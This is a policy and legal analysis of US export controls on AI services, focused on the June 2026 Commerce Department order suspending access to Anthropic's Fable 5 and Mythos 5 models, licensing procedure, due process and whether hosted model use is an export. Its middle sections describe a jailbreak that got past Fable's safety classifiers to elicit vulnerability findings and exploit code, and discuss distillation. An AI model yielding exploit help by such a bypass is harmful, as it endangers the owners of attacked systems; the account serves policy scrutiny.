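# Predictable rules, partner consultation and due process in export controls on AI services

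## How export controls work and what they can restrict in AI

Export controls are government rules that require a license to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain places, persons or uses. They cover weapons and "dual-use" items, which have civilian uses but would also help an army, a terrorist group or a weapons program. They were first applied to AI through its hardware, when the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. In 2026 the US government extended them to AI services, which give access to AI without delivering a product. A June order required a license before any foreigner could use two models that Anthropic runs on its own servers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called this the first known American use of export controls on a particular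 frontier model. A November rule then covered data centers abroad that rent out computing power.

When export controls restrict an AI service, people who depend on it may reasonably want to know whether they could have foreseen the restriction, whether their own government had any say in it, and whether anyone will hear their objection. The answers depend largely on laws and procedures that are older than AI. The American ones matter most because most of the cases so far are American.

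### Who runs the American system

*AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) compares three American regimes. The Treasury runs sanctions, the State Department licenses weapons exports, and the Commerce Department handles dual-use items through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Congress gave BIS its present powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), and BIS exercises them by issuing the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Roughly, ECRA lets the Commerce Department restrict exports on grounds of national security and foreign policy, and the EAR specify which chips are restricted and for which countries.

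ECRA also lets BIS skip notice and comment, the procedure that normally requires American agencies to publish a draft rule and consider the public's replies before the rule takes effect. BIS regularly cites the section of the statute that allows this, for instance in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026).

### One order from Warsaw, step by step

When an engineer in Warsaw sends a prompt to a model on a server in Virginia, the exchange fits the EAR awkwardly, because the regulations got their present layout in 1996 and are mostly written for shipments. The licensing sequence is easier to follow for a physical export. Suppose the engineer's firm orders a rack of AI chips from an American seller to run models in its own building.

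The seller has to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists these as five questions.

**Is the item subject to the EAR?** The EAR generally cover American-origin goods, software and technology, unless another agency has exclusive control over their export. They mostly exclude software and technology that anyone can freely obtain. They also cover some foreign-made goods, either because the goods contain more than a set share of controlled American parts or because they are the direct product of American technology. A chip made in Taiwan and shipped directly to Warsaw can therefore need an American license. If an item is not subject to the EAR, the seller has no obligations under them.

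Each entry on the Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips are listed under ECCN 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. The seller classifies its own goods and is responsible for any mistake. It may also ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a classification, and BIS must reply within 14 days, according to its *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*. Anything that is subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) but not on the list, such as an office chair, falls into a catch-all category called EAR99.

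**Where is it going?** For most entries, the seller looks up the destination in the Country Chart, a grid in which an X means that a license is required. For advanced chips, the regulations name the destinations more directly. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) lists three groups of countries of concern, including the group under American arms embargo that contains China, as well as Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Poland is not among them, so the destination does not trigger a license requirement. If the buyer had put its server room in Kuala Lumpur, the seller would need a license, unless the buyer had an American parent and the seller filed the required reports.

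**Who will use it, and for what?** An order that passes every earlier step can still fail this one. An *end-user control* applies to named buyers, such as the companies and institutions on BIS's Entity List. Exports to anyone on that list, which includes Huawei, need a license. An *end-use control* requires a license depending on what the item will be used for or by whom, whether or not the item is on the control list. An ordinary pump needs no license for most of the world, but it does if the seller knows it will help make chips at an advanced chip factory in China. For the Warsaw order, this step depends on who owns the firm. If its ultimate parent is headquartered in Beijing, the seller needs a license even though the chips will never leave Poland.

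License exceptions are standing permissions that let a seller who meets their conditions ship without applying for a license. They mainly apply to list-based requirements and are generally unavailable for end-use and end-user controls.

If the Warsaw firm turns out to have a Chinese parent, the seller must apply to BIS for a license. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may each review any application. Within nine days of registering the application, BIS must approve it, give notice that it intends to deny it, return it, or refer it to the other departments. A department that receives it has 30 days to make a recommendation, and one that does not respond in that time is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the dispute goes to an Operating Committee, whose chair decides. A department that disagrees with the decision has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee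 on Export Policy, which decides by vote. It may then appeal to a board under the Secretary of Commerce, which also votes, and finally to the President.

The whole licensing process is supposed to take no more than 90 days, not counting the time American officials spend checking the recipient or waiting for a foreign government's assurance about how the buyer will use the goods. The limit also excludes time spent consulting other governments when an international arrangement requires that consultation before a license can be issued.

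If BIS intends to deny a license, it must notify the applicant in writing. The notice must give the legal basis, any changes that would lead BIS to reconsider, the name of an official to contact, and how to appeal. It must also explain the specific considerations behind the decision, as far as national security and foreign policy allow. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS tells the applicant otherwise, the denial becomes final on the 45th day, and the applicant then has another 45 days to appeal. These rights belong to the applicant, which here is the American seller, so the firm in Warsaw learns only what the seller tells it. Even after granting a license, BIS can revoke it without notice.

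### Controls without a shipment or a draft rule

An export can take place entirely inside the United States. Suppose a Polish engineer takes a job in Virginia and a colleague there shows her controlled source code, the human-readable text of a program. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, the colleague has made a *deemed export* to Poland. The rule treats the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If the engineer had since become a permanent resident of Canada, the export would be to Canada. The rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The Bureau defines a release as an inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or an oral or written exchange of it.

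BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company. It sends the company an *"is informed" letter* saying that a given export now needs a license, with immediate effect and no public rulemaking. One version of this power, in BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, applies where BIS sees an unacceptable risk that goods will end up in a use those rules restrict. The notice must come from, or at the direction of, the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration. It can be a phone call, provided that a signed letter follows within two working days. So BIS could call the chip seller about its customer in Warsaw, and from that moment the seller could not ship without a license. A rival seller that got no call would still have only the published rules to follow. BIS lists nine similar powers under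 which even goods already in transit must stop where they are.

In the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), Congress told the executive branch to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" through a process that includes notice and comment. The same section, reprinted in LegalFix's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, also allows interim controls on these technologies, "such as by informing a person that a license is required."

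When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wants to bind everyone quickly, it issues an *interim final rule*, which takes effect at once, and takes comments afterwards. It issued the October 2022 chip controls this way and responded to comments on their central part a year later in another interim final rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The November 2026 rule on data centers was also an interim final rule. It bound companies from November 19, and the public has until January 19, 2027 to comment.

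*Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the think tank CSIS, describes another type of control, the services control, which restricts what American people and companies may do even when no controlled item is involved. In October 2022, for example, BIS told them they needed a license to support advanced chip production in China. "Service" here means help that an American person or company gives, not an AI service.

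### Four things a government can try to control

The engineer in Warsaw can get answers from an AI model in four ways, and a government can restrict something different in each.

| Object of control | What happens | What crosses a border | What stays in Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Her firm buys a server and runs a model on it in Warsaw | The hardware | Nothing |
| Rented computing power | She runs her own model on chips that she rents by the hour | Her program and data going out, results coming back | The chips |
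| Model weights | She downloads the numbers that a model learned in training, and runs it on her own machines | A copy of the file | The developer's own copy |
| Use of a hosted model | She sends a prompt | The text of the prompt and the text of the answer | The chips and the weights |

Chips go through the whole licensing sequence, as the firm's order did.

In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and it reaffirmed this position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent, in a third country, chips that nobody could have shipped to it without a license. The November rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced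 Semiconductors* (2026), narrows that gap by controlling the chips rather than the act of renting. A seller now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the center will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export rules. The requirement can also arise later, when a data center that already has its chips takes on such a customer. A data center in Warsaw may still rent to a Polish firm as before, but renting at that scale to a company headquartered in Beijing requires a license.

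In January 2025, during its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that created a separate ECCN, 4E091, for the weights of certain models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, and the November 2026 rule removed the ECCN. The EAR do not cover published software and technology, so they do not apply to weights that a developer publishes for anyone to download and pass on.

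Users send prompts to a hosted model, which runs on its provider's servers, so its weights never reach them. Wiley reports that BIS has historically taken the view that a company exports nothing when it lets foreigners use software on an American server, as long as they cannot download it and receive no code, license key or controlled technology. Lawyers dispute whether a model's answers can amount to a release of technology. The June 2026 order required a license for this kind of remote use.

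### Predictability, consultation and due process

A restriction on any of the four can be well or badly made, and three conditions bear on which it is.

*Predictability* means that people bound by a restriction can work out in advance, from published text, whether an act needs permission and what would change the answer.

*Consultation* means that before a restriction takes effect, the government imposing it tells the partner governments whose people it would affect, early enough for their replies to change the restriction.

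*Due process* means that a person who loses access because of a restriction gets notice, the reasons for the decision, and a chance to appeal to someone who can reverse it.

An export control can provide predictable rules, partner consultation or due process without providing the other two. Washington could publish a rule, a year before it takes effect, that no one in Poland may use hosted models above a stated level of capability. A Polish engineer would know which models she could use, but her government would not have been consulted and she would have no way to appeal. Or American officials could agree with their Polish counterparts, over several weeks of private talks, that her firm should lose access. The firm would find out only when its login failed, with no published criteria to explain the decision and no one to write to. Or American officials could cut the firm off overnight by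 letter, on grounds nobody could have foreseen and without consulting the Polish government, but give their reasons in full, allow 20 days for a reply and name an official who could restore access.

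## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

On Friday, June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department issued a letter requiring a license before any foreigner could use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The Department did not give full reasons or allow 20 days for a reply. Users lost access overnight because Anthropic could not tell which of them were foreign and turned both models off for everyone. The Department withdrew the requirement 18 days later.

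### The release on June 9

Anthropic had released the models on the Tuesday of that week. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only their safeguards differ. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a program in which vetted organizations use such models to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor an exchange and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to also block many harmless requests, to leave a margin for error.

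The government knew that the release was coming. The American government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had given the government the release date several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Both claims come from Anthropic's side. In any case, Anthropic didn't need formal approval, because an executive order President Trump had signed on June 2 made testing before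 release voluntary.

Officials already distrusted Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk earlier in the year, and the company and the government had more recently quarreled over who could use an earlier Mythos model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organizations that would get access, the administration approved it, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One addition was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Even so, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

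### From Amazon's report to the letter

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable that week and found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that got past its safeguards. They used it to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

The government learned of the finding on Thursday, June 11, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, according to Herrera and Nolan. Jassy also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him, including those of other companies. At least five other companies called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, Axios reported.

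The government and Anthropic give conflicting accounts of that Friday. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. David Sacks, an administration adviser and former AI czar, wrote the next day that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined. Sacks said the administration then issued the order "reluctantly," Tom's Hardware reported. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat," which the caller did not explain. Amodei and colleagues then argued that the jailbreak was simple, that other models could do the same things, and that it revealed no flaw in Fable's safety systems.

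In both accounts, the government asked before it ordered, and Anthropic kept the models running. They differ over how long Anthropic had and how much officials told it. Anthropic already knew about Amazon's finding, but it could hardly have repaired the model in 90 minutes, so in practice the choice at 1 p.m. was whether to withdraw it. Declining to withdraw a model in response to a phone call is a smaller refusal than declining to fix a known flaw, which is how Sacks described Anthropic's decision.

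The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline around the world.

### The text of the letter

On June 16, Bloomberg published the "is informed" letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's reporting, quotes the main sentence. Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located." The regulations define a foreign person, roughly, as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States, or an organization incorporated outside the country. The requirement therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick explained how to apply and threatened "prompt criminal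 and civil penalties" for failing to comply.

He cited two sources of authority, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was the Export Control Reform Act's section on interim controls. The other was a provision of the Export Administration Regulations that lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) send such a letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

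Lutnick did warn that military-intelligence users in such countries might deploy the models, but he gave no facts to support this. Anthropic had to work out from conversations that the jailbreak was the cause. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. He also did not explain why a provision about particular countries justified a restriction on everyone else's citizens. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the provision that way.

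### Could Anthropic have complied more narrowly?

Anthropic said it cut off Americans along with foreigners because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States.

Checking identity documents would have helped only a little. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* describes how, earlier in June, Anthropic had changed its privacy policy so that it could ask users to upload a driver's license or passport "in certain circumstances." But a driver's license does not prove citizenship, and Anthropic put the number of people with access to Fable in the hundreds of millions. Export licenses would not have been a quicker solution. The law firm Steptoe noted that to keep the models available,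 Anthropic would have needed licenses covering every foreign national who used them. Nobody could have listed all of those users, because the service was open to the public.

The complete shutdown is harder to justify for Mythos 5. Only a small number of known organizations had the model, and they presumably knew which of their employees were foreign. Anthropic could have asked each organization to block those employees from using it. That would have taken a few days and carried a risk of criminal penalties if a partner made a mistake, and some of Anthropic's own engineers would still have lost access. So the complete shutdown of Fable looks close to unavoidable, at least at first, but a narrower arrangement for Mythos was probably possible within a week or so.

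The government could also have written a narrower order. Anthropic was already keeping its best models from foreign adversaries, according to Axios, so a license requirement for China, Russia and the other countries in the military-intelligence provision would not have affected most users. A Chinese intelligence officer could evade that requirement by logging in from Toronto under a false name, but the same officer could evade the June 12 order by posing as an American, because it was written to leave Americans' access intact.

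### Two weeks of negotiation

Over the weekend Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organized an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signers by Sunday evening, June 14, and Reuters soon counted more than 80. The signers included security chiefs, researchers and executives from companies such as Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. They argued mainly that the order hurt defenders of computer systems more than attackers, because it took away the best tool for finding flaws while other models, including Chinese ones, still offered comparable abilities. Defense One (2026) reported that they also asked for rules made through a democratic process and for transparent enforcement with "appropriate time given to remediate."

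Anthropic's technical staff met National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan summarize, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say that no such safeguards exist for any model, and Anthropic had said much the same when it released Fable. By Tuesday the talks had stalled.

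On June 18, nearly a week after the order, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked when officials had first raised their concerns with Anthropic, whether the company had seen the factual basis for them and had a chance to fix the problem, and whether the Department had tested other companies' models against the same standard. They also asked what criteria would lead the Department to lift the requirement and who could decide to restore access. On June 23 an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

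The Commerce Department first eased the order on June 26. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that talks had "yielded significant progress." Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to organizations named in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The annex listed more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to a source cited in *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report published by the South China Morning Post. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time." The restrictions on Fable did not change.

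Amazon had reported a way around Fable's safeguards, yet the model with fewer safeguards came back first. This order makes sense if the government was worried about who held the capability, since officials could approve a hundred named organizations but not the general public. The organizations approved that day were all American, so they did not include Project Glasswing's foreign members.

On June 30 Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). In a letter to Anthropic, he tied the withdrawal to the company's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Lutnick added that the Department could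 reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Fable returned to users worldwide on July 1. Asked in an interview in September whether he trusted Amodei, Lutnick said that his administration trusted Anthropic and that "they've done what we asked" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026).

### How much did the jailbreak matter?

The government's case is best judged by what officials knew on the night of June 11. A company that had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and so had strong reason not to damage it, had told them that its researchers could get past Fable's safeguards. Other companies called too. Anthropic itself considered the model behind those safeguards too dangerous to release to the public. By the officials' account, Anthropic then dismissed the finding as isolated and would not fix the model or pause access. A source familiar with the government's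 thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness."

Dilyn Loveless, writing as an export attorney in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, argues that the conservative course is to stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. Loveless reasons that a mistaken suspension can end as soon as someone finds the mistake. But if the jailbreak really did open up Mythos's abilities, foreign intelligence services could have spent the weekend collecting ways into American computer systems, and no later order would have taken that knowledge back.

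Anthropic replied that the jailbreak did not unlock any of Mythos's abilities. To test this, it gave the tasks in Amazon's report to weaker models. Many of them, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable. Anthropic also tested the one case in which Fable had written code to exploit a vulnerability, which its June 12 statement had not mentioned. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had unlocked only the routine defensive work that its classifiers block as a margin for error.

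These tests are strong evidence about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about what a more persistent attacker could have got from the same technique, which was the government's real concern. An administration official told Axios that other models were no threat because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. If the jailbroken Fable was as capable as Mythos, it hardly matters that Haiku could handle the examples Amazon chose.

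Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic on this point. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Stamos said that Fable could produce a proof of concept for a vulnerability, but only the Mythos models could turn one into a fully autonomous attack. He added that nobody could give Fable the entire Linux operating system and have it find every bug, and that Amazon was not claiming otherwise.

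Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's own testers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Fable's safeguards in both their original and improved forms and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." That fits poorly with July testimony from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, who told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model, according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. If CAISI did find a serious risk before June 12, that would do much to justify the order, but Kessler did not describe such a finding in the testimony that S&P Global reported.

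Anthropic also built a new classifier with the government's help. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more innocent requests during ordinary programming. The system passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could produce the same exploit demonstration in Anthropic's tests. So if Anthropic is right about the jailbreak, the classifier introduced with Fable's return did little to change what an attacker could obtain.

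On the public evidence, Anthropic's technical argument is stronger than the government's. A brief pause on June 12 was still justifiable, because officials did not yet have these test results and could not have recovered stolen knowledge. It is harder to justify an 18-day pause on the same grounds, or a pause on a Mythos model that only vetted partners could use.

### GPT-5.6, a restriction with no order

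While Anthropic was negotiating, the government restricted a second company's models without issuing an order. The White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. It was the first time the American government had asked a company to limit a model before its release.

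OpenAI agreed. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, published on June 26, 2026, announced a limited preview for "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government." It added that such a process should not become "the long-term default," since it kept the best tools from users, companies and defenders. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release* cites a report that the administration approved customers case by case, and notes that its criteria were unclear. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI launched the model publicly on July 9.

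When a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light," a White House official objected. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), because the June 2 executive order bars mandatory licensing and leaves the timing of releases to the companies. That is probably right legally, but OpenAI made its decision two weeks after Commerce had forced a competitor's models offline. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's voluntary path. It is hard to say how much this pressure influenced OpenAI, which had been working with officials on the release since before the Anthropic order. The effect on companies waiting for access was similar in both cases, but OpenAI's customers had no letter to read and no license requirement to challenge in court.

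### What the government provided and what it left out

Anthropic got some elements of a fair procedure with the June 12 order, mostly by telephone. The right-hand column lists the elements that Anthropic, its customers or allied governments did not get.

| | Provided | Not provided |
|---|---|---|
| Prior notice | A call at 1 p.m. on June 12, by Anthropic's account, or talks from early that morning, by an official's | Any official notice to customers before they lost access |
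| Written reasons | Two legal provisions and a stated risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | The facts behind that risk |
| Evidence | An oral description of a jailbreak | Written evidence from the government, as of June 12 |
| Time to reply | 90 minutes to take the models down, by Anthropic's account, and several hours of calls | Any period for a reply between the letter and its taking effect |
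| Route of appeal | Instructions for requesting a license, and negotiations with the officials who had imposed the order | Any known procedure for contesting the order itself before someone independent of those officials |
| Warning to partner governments | None on the public record | A chance to object before their citizens lost access |

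## Is using a hosted AI model an export?

The June order rested on export law, so the Commerce Department needed an export to restrict. Lawyers disagree over whether an export takes place when an engineer in Warsaw sends a prompt to a server in Virginia and reads the reply. Going by what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had published before June 2026, using a hosted model is generally not an export, though some of the model's replies may be.

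Lutnick did not set out the Department's legal reasoning in the letter. From its wording and the regulations behind it, the argument probably runs like this:

1. A model such as Fable 5 is technology that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover.
2. A company that lets a foreign person use the model releases that technology to them.
3. Releasing technology to a foreign person is an export if they are abroad, and a deemed export if they are in the United States.
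4. BIS can therefore require a license by sending the company a letter.

Harvard Law Review reports that the letter covered both "sending or taking" the models out of the country and "release of the model" to foreigners. The Department kept this vocabulary, and the theory behind it, when it withdrew the restriction. The June 26 letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, lifted the license requirement for approved organizations, "including deemed exports and reexports." The June 30 letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), also referred to deemed exports of the two models.

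Most lawyers accept that releasing controlled technology to a foreigner can be an export, and that BIS can require licenses by letter. They disagree about whether a model is technology, and even more about whether using a model counts as releasing it.

### Is a model technology?

The EAR define technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, among other activities. Model weights fit this definition best. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls them "the actual technology item itself," and BIS treated certain weights as technology in the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS has since removed the entry for those weights from the control list, but an "is informed" letter can cover items that are not on the list.

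But Lutnick's letter named the models, not their weights. Mayer Brown considers this a first, since even the Diffusion Rule left open whether a model is itself technology. Lutnick also did not identify any item that the two models are necessary for developing, producing or using. The word "models" appears in the EAR's definition of technology, alongside blueprints, diagrams and formulae, but it has been there since at least 1996.

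The exception for published software looks too narrow to cover Fable, although Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could plausibly have relied on it because so many people could use Fable. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), software counts as published when it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination." Fable's users could send it prompts, but they could not copy it and pass it on.

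So the government can probably defend its claim that the EAR cover the model, at least if "model" means the weights and the software that runs them. But the user receives neither, which makes it difficult for the government to treat use of a hosted model as an export.

### Does using a model release it?

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), an inspection counts as a release only if it reveals technology or source code. When BIS adopted this definition, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. Three commenters asked BIS to say more explicitly that an inspection must *actually* reveal the technology. BIS declined because it thought the text was already clear.

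Someone chatting with Fable sees the prompt and the reply, but not the weights, architecture or source code, so it is hard to say that the exchange reveals the model.

The EAR also restrict passwords and decryption keys. A person who hands one over, knowing that it will lead to an unauthorized release, needs the same permission as for handing over the technology. A Fable login lets a customer send prompts but does not give access to the model's weights, so this rule could help the government only if using the model already counts as a release.

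The Bureau of Industry and Security excludes object code, or machine-readable programs, from deemed exports. The government therefore risks losing its case against foreign users on American soil if it describes the model as a program that runs on a computer. If it instead describes the model as technology, it has to show that using the model reveals that technology.

BIS's record on cloud computing also weakens the government's case. DeButts (2014) counts three advisory opinions on the subject, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. In the earliest, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that rented computing capacity falls outside the EAR because the provider does not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the user.

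The company that asked for the opinion also asked whether it had to find out its customers' nationality, and BIS said no. This helps explain Anthropic's predicament on June 12. The order suddenly made nationality information essential, after BIS had told providers for 17 years that they did not need to collect it.

The customer in the 2009 opinion used rented machines to run a program on its own data. With a hosted model, the provider supplies the program as well as the machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) covers a closer case, in which foreigners use an application on an American server without downloading it. BIS wrote that "there is no export of software," even when the users are foreign governments and the software contains encryption that would otherwise have needed a license for them. But it added that "there may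 be export of technology in this context."

Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions are still on BIS's website. BIS gave the same general account in its 2016 rulemaking, saying that the EAR do not control services as such, with two exceptions. One covers certain American help with missiles and chemical or biological weapons, and the other covers servicing an item involved in a violation.

These opinions do not fully bind the government. BIS warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations, and a model that can explain how to break into a network differs from an empty server. But if BIS now thinks that its earlier opinions do not cover hosted AI, it could say so publicly, and other providers would know what rules apply to them.

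### Distillation and dangerous answers

The government's defenders have two replies. One relies on distillation, in which a group sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers, which can give the rival some of the same abilities. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese labs such as DeepSeek do this to its models. They argue that if access gives a foreign lab much of what the weights would, the law should treat access as a release.

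Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a single-source report that officials were worried about this in June because a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

The Harvard Law Review answers the legal argument with the example of object code. A skilled programmer can slowly and with difficulty reconstruct source code from object code, but the EAR do not treat giving someone object code as a release of the source code. It would be odd to treat distillation more strictly. Even if a court accepted the argument, it would mainly justify limits on bulk collection. A lab that sends millions of prompts may end up with a copy of some of the model's abilities, unlike a paralegal who asks about a contract.

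The other reply, that the model's answers may themselves be exports, is more convincing. If an American engineer emails a client in Warsaw unpublished instructions for making a controlled item, the email is an export of technology. It is hard to see why that should change if a model writes the email. Rozenshtein says the EAR's definition of technology arguably covers answers that help someone develop or use controlled equipment or software for cyberattacks. BIS's 2014 remark about a possible export of technology is also consistent with this reading.

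Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models rather than particular answers, and did not say which controlled items the answers might help someone make. Both points seem right. Its objection that answers which do not exist yet are only "potential access" is less persuasive, because every license requirement concerns exports that have not happened yet.

A larger problem is that most of a model's answers are not controlled technology. The EAR do not cover a translation of a love letter or an explanation that repeats a published textbook. To justify blocking every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous answers from the rest. As Rozenshtein points out, the legal question then depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

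Anthropic could also borrow an argument from the 2016 rulemaking, where BIS explained that a hacker who takes controlled technology from a database causes its release, and the database's unwitting owner does not. Someone who jailbreaks Fable is in a somewhat similar position to the hacker. The comparison is imperfect because Fable writes the dangerous answer itself, and because by June 12 Anthropic was not entirely unwitting, since Amazon had told it about one jailbreak. Still, it suggests that BIS could act against the user who extracts the technology without banning everyone else.

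### The two provisions Lutnick cited

Both legal provisions in the June 12 letter apply to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, but neither states that using a hosted model is any of these.

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies. In the text that LegalFix reprints, these controls apply to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)." That subsection requires several departments to identify the technology together, with a period for public comment. They must consider how far other countries have developed it, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread. When deciding how strict a control to impose, the Secretary must also consider which countries are already restricted and the technology's potential users and uses.

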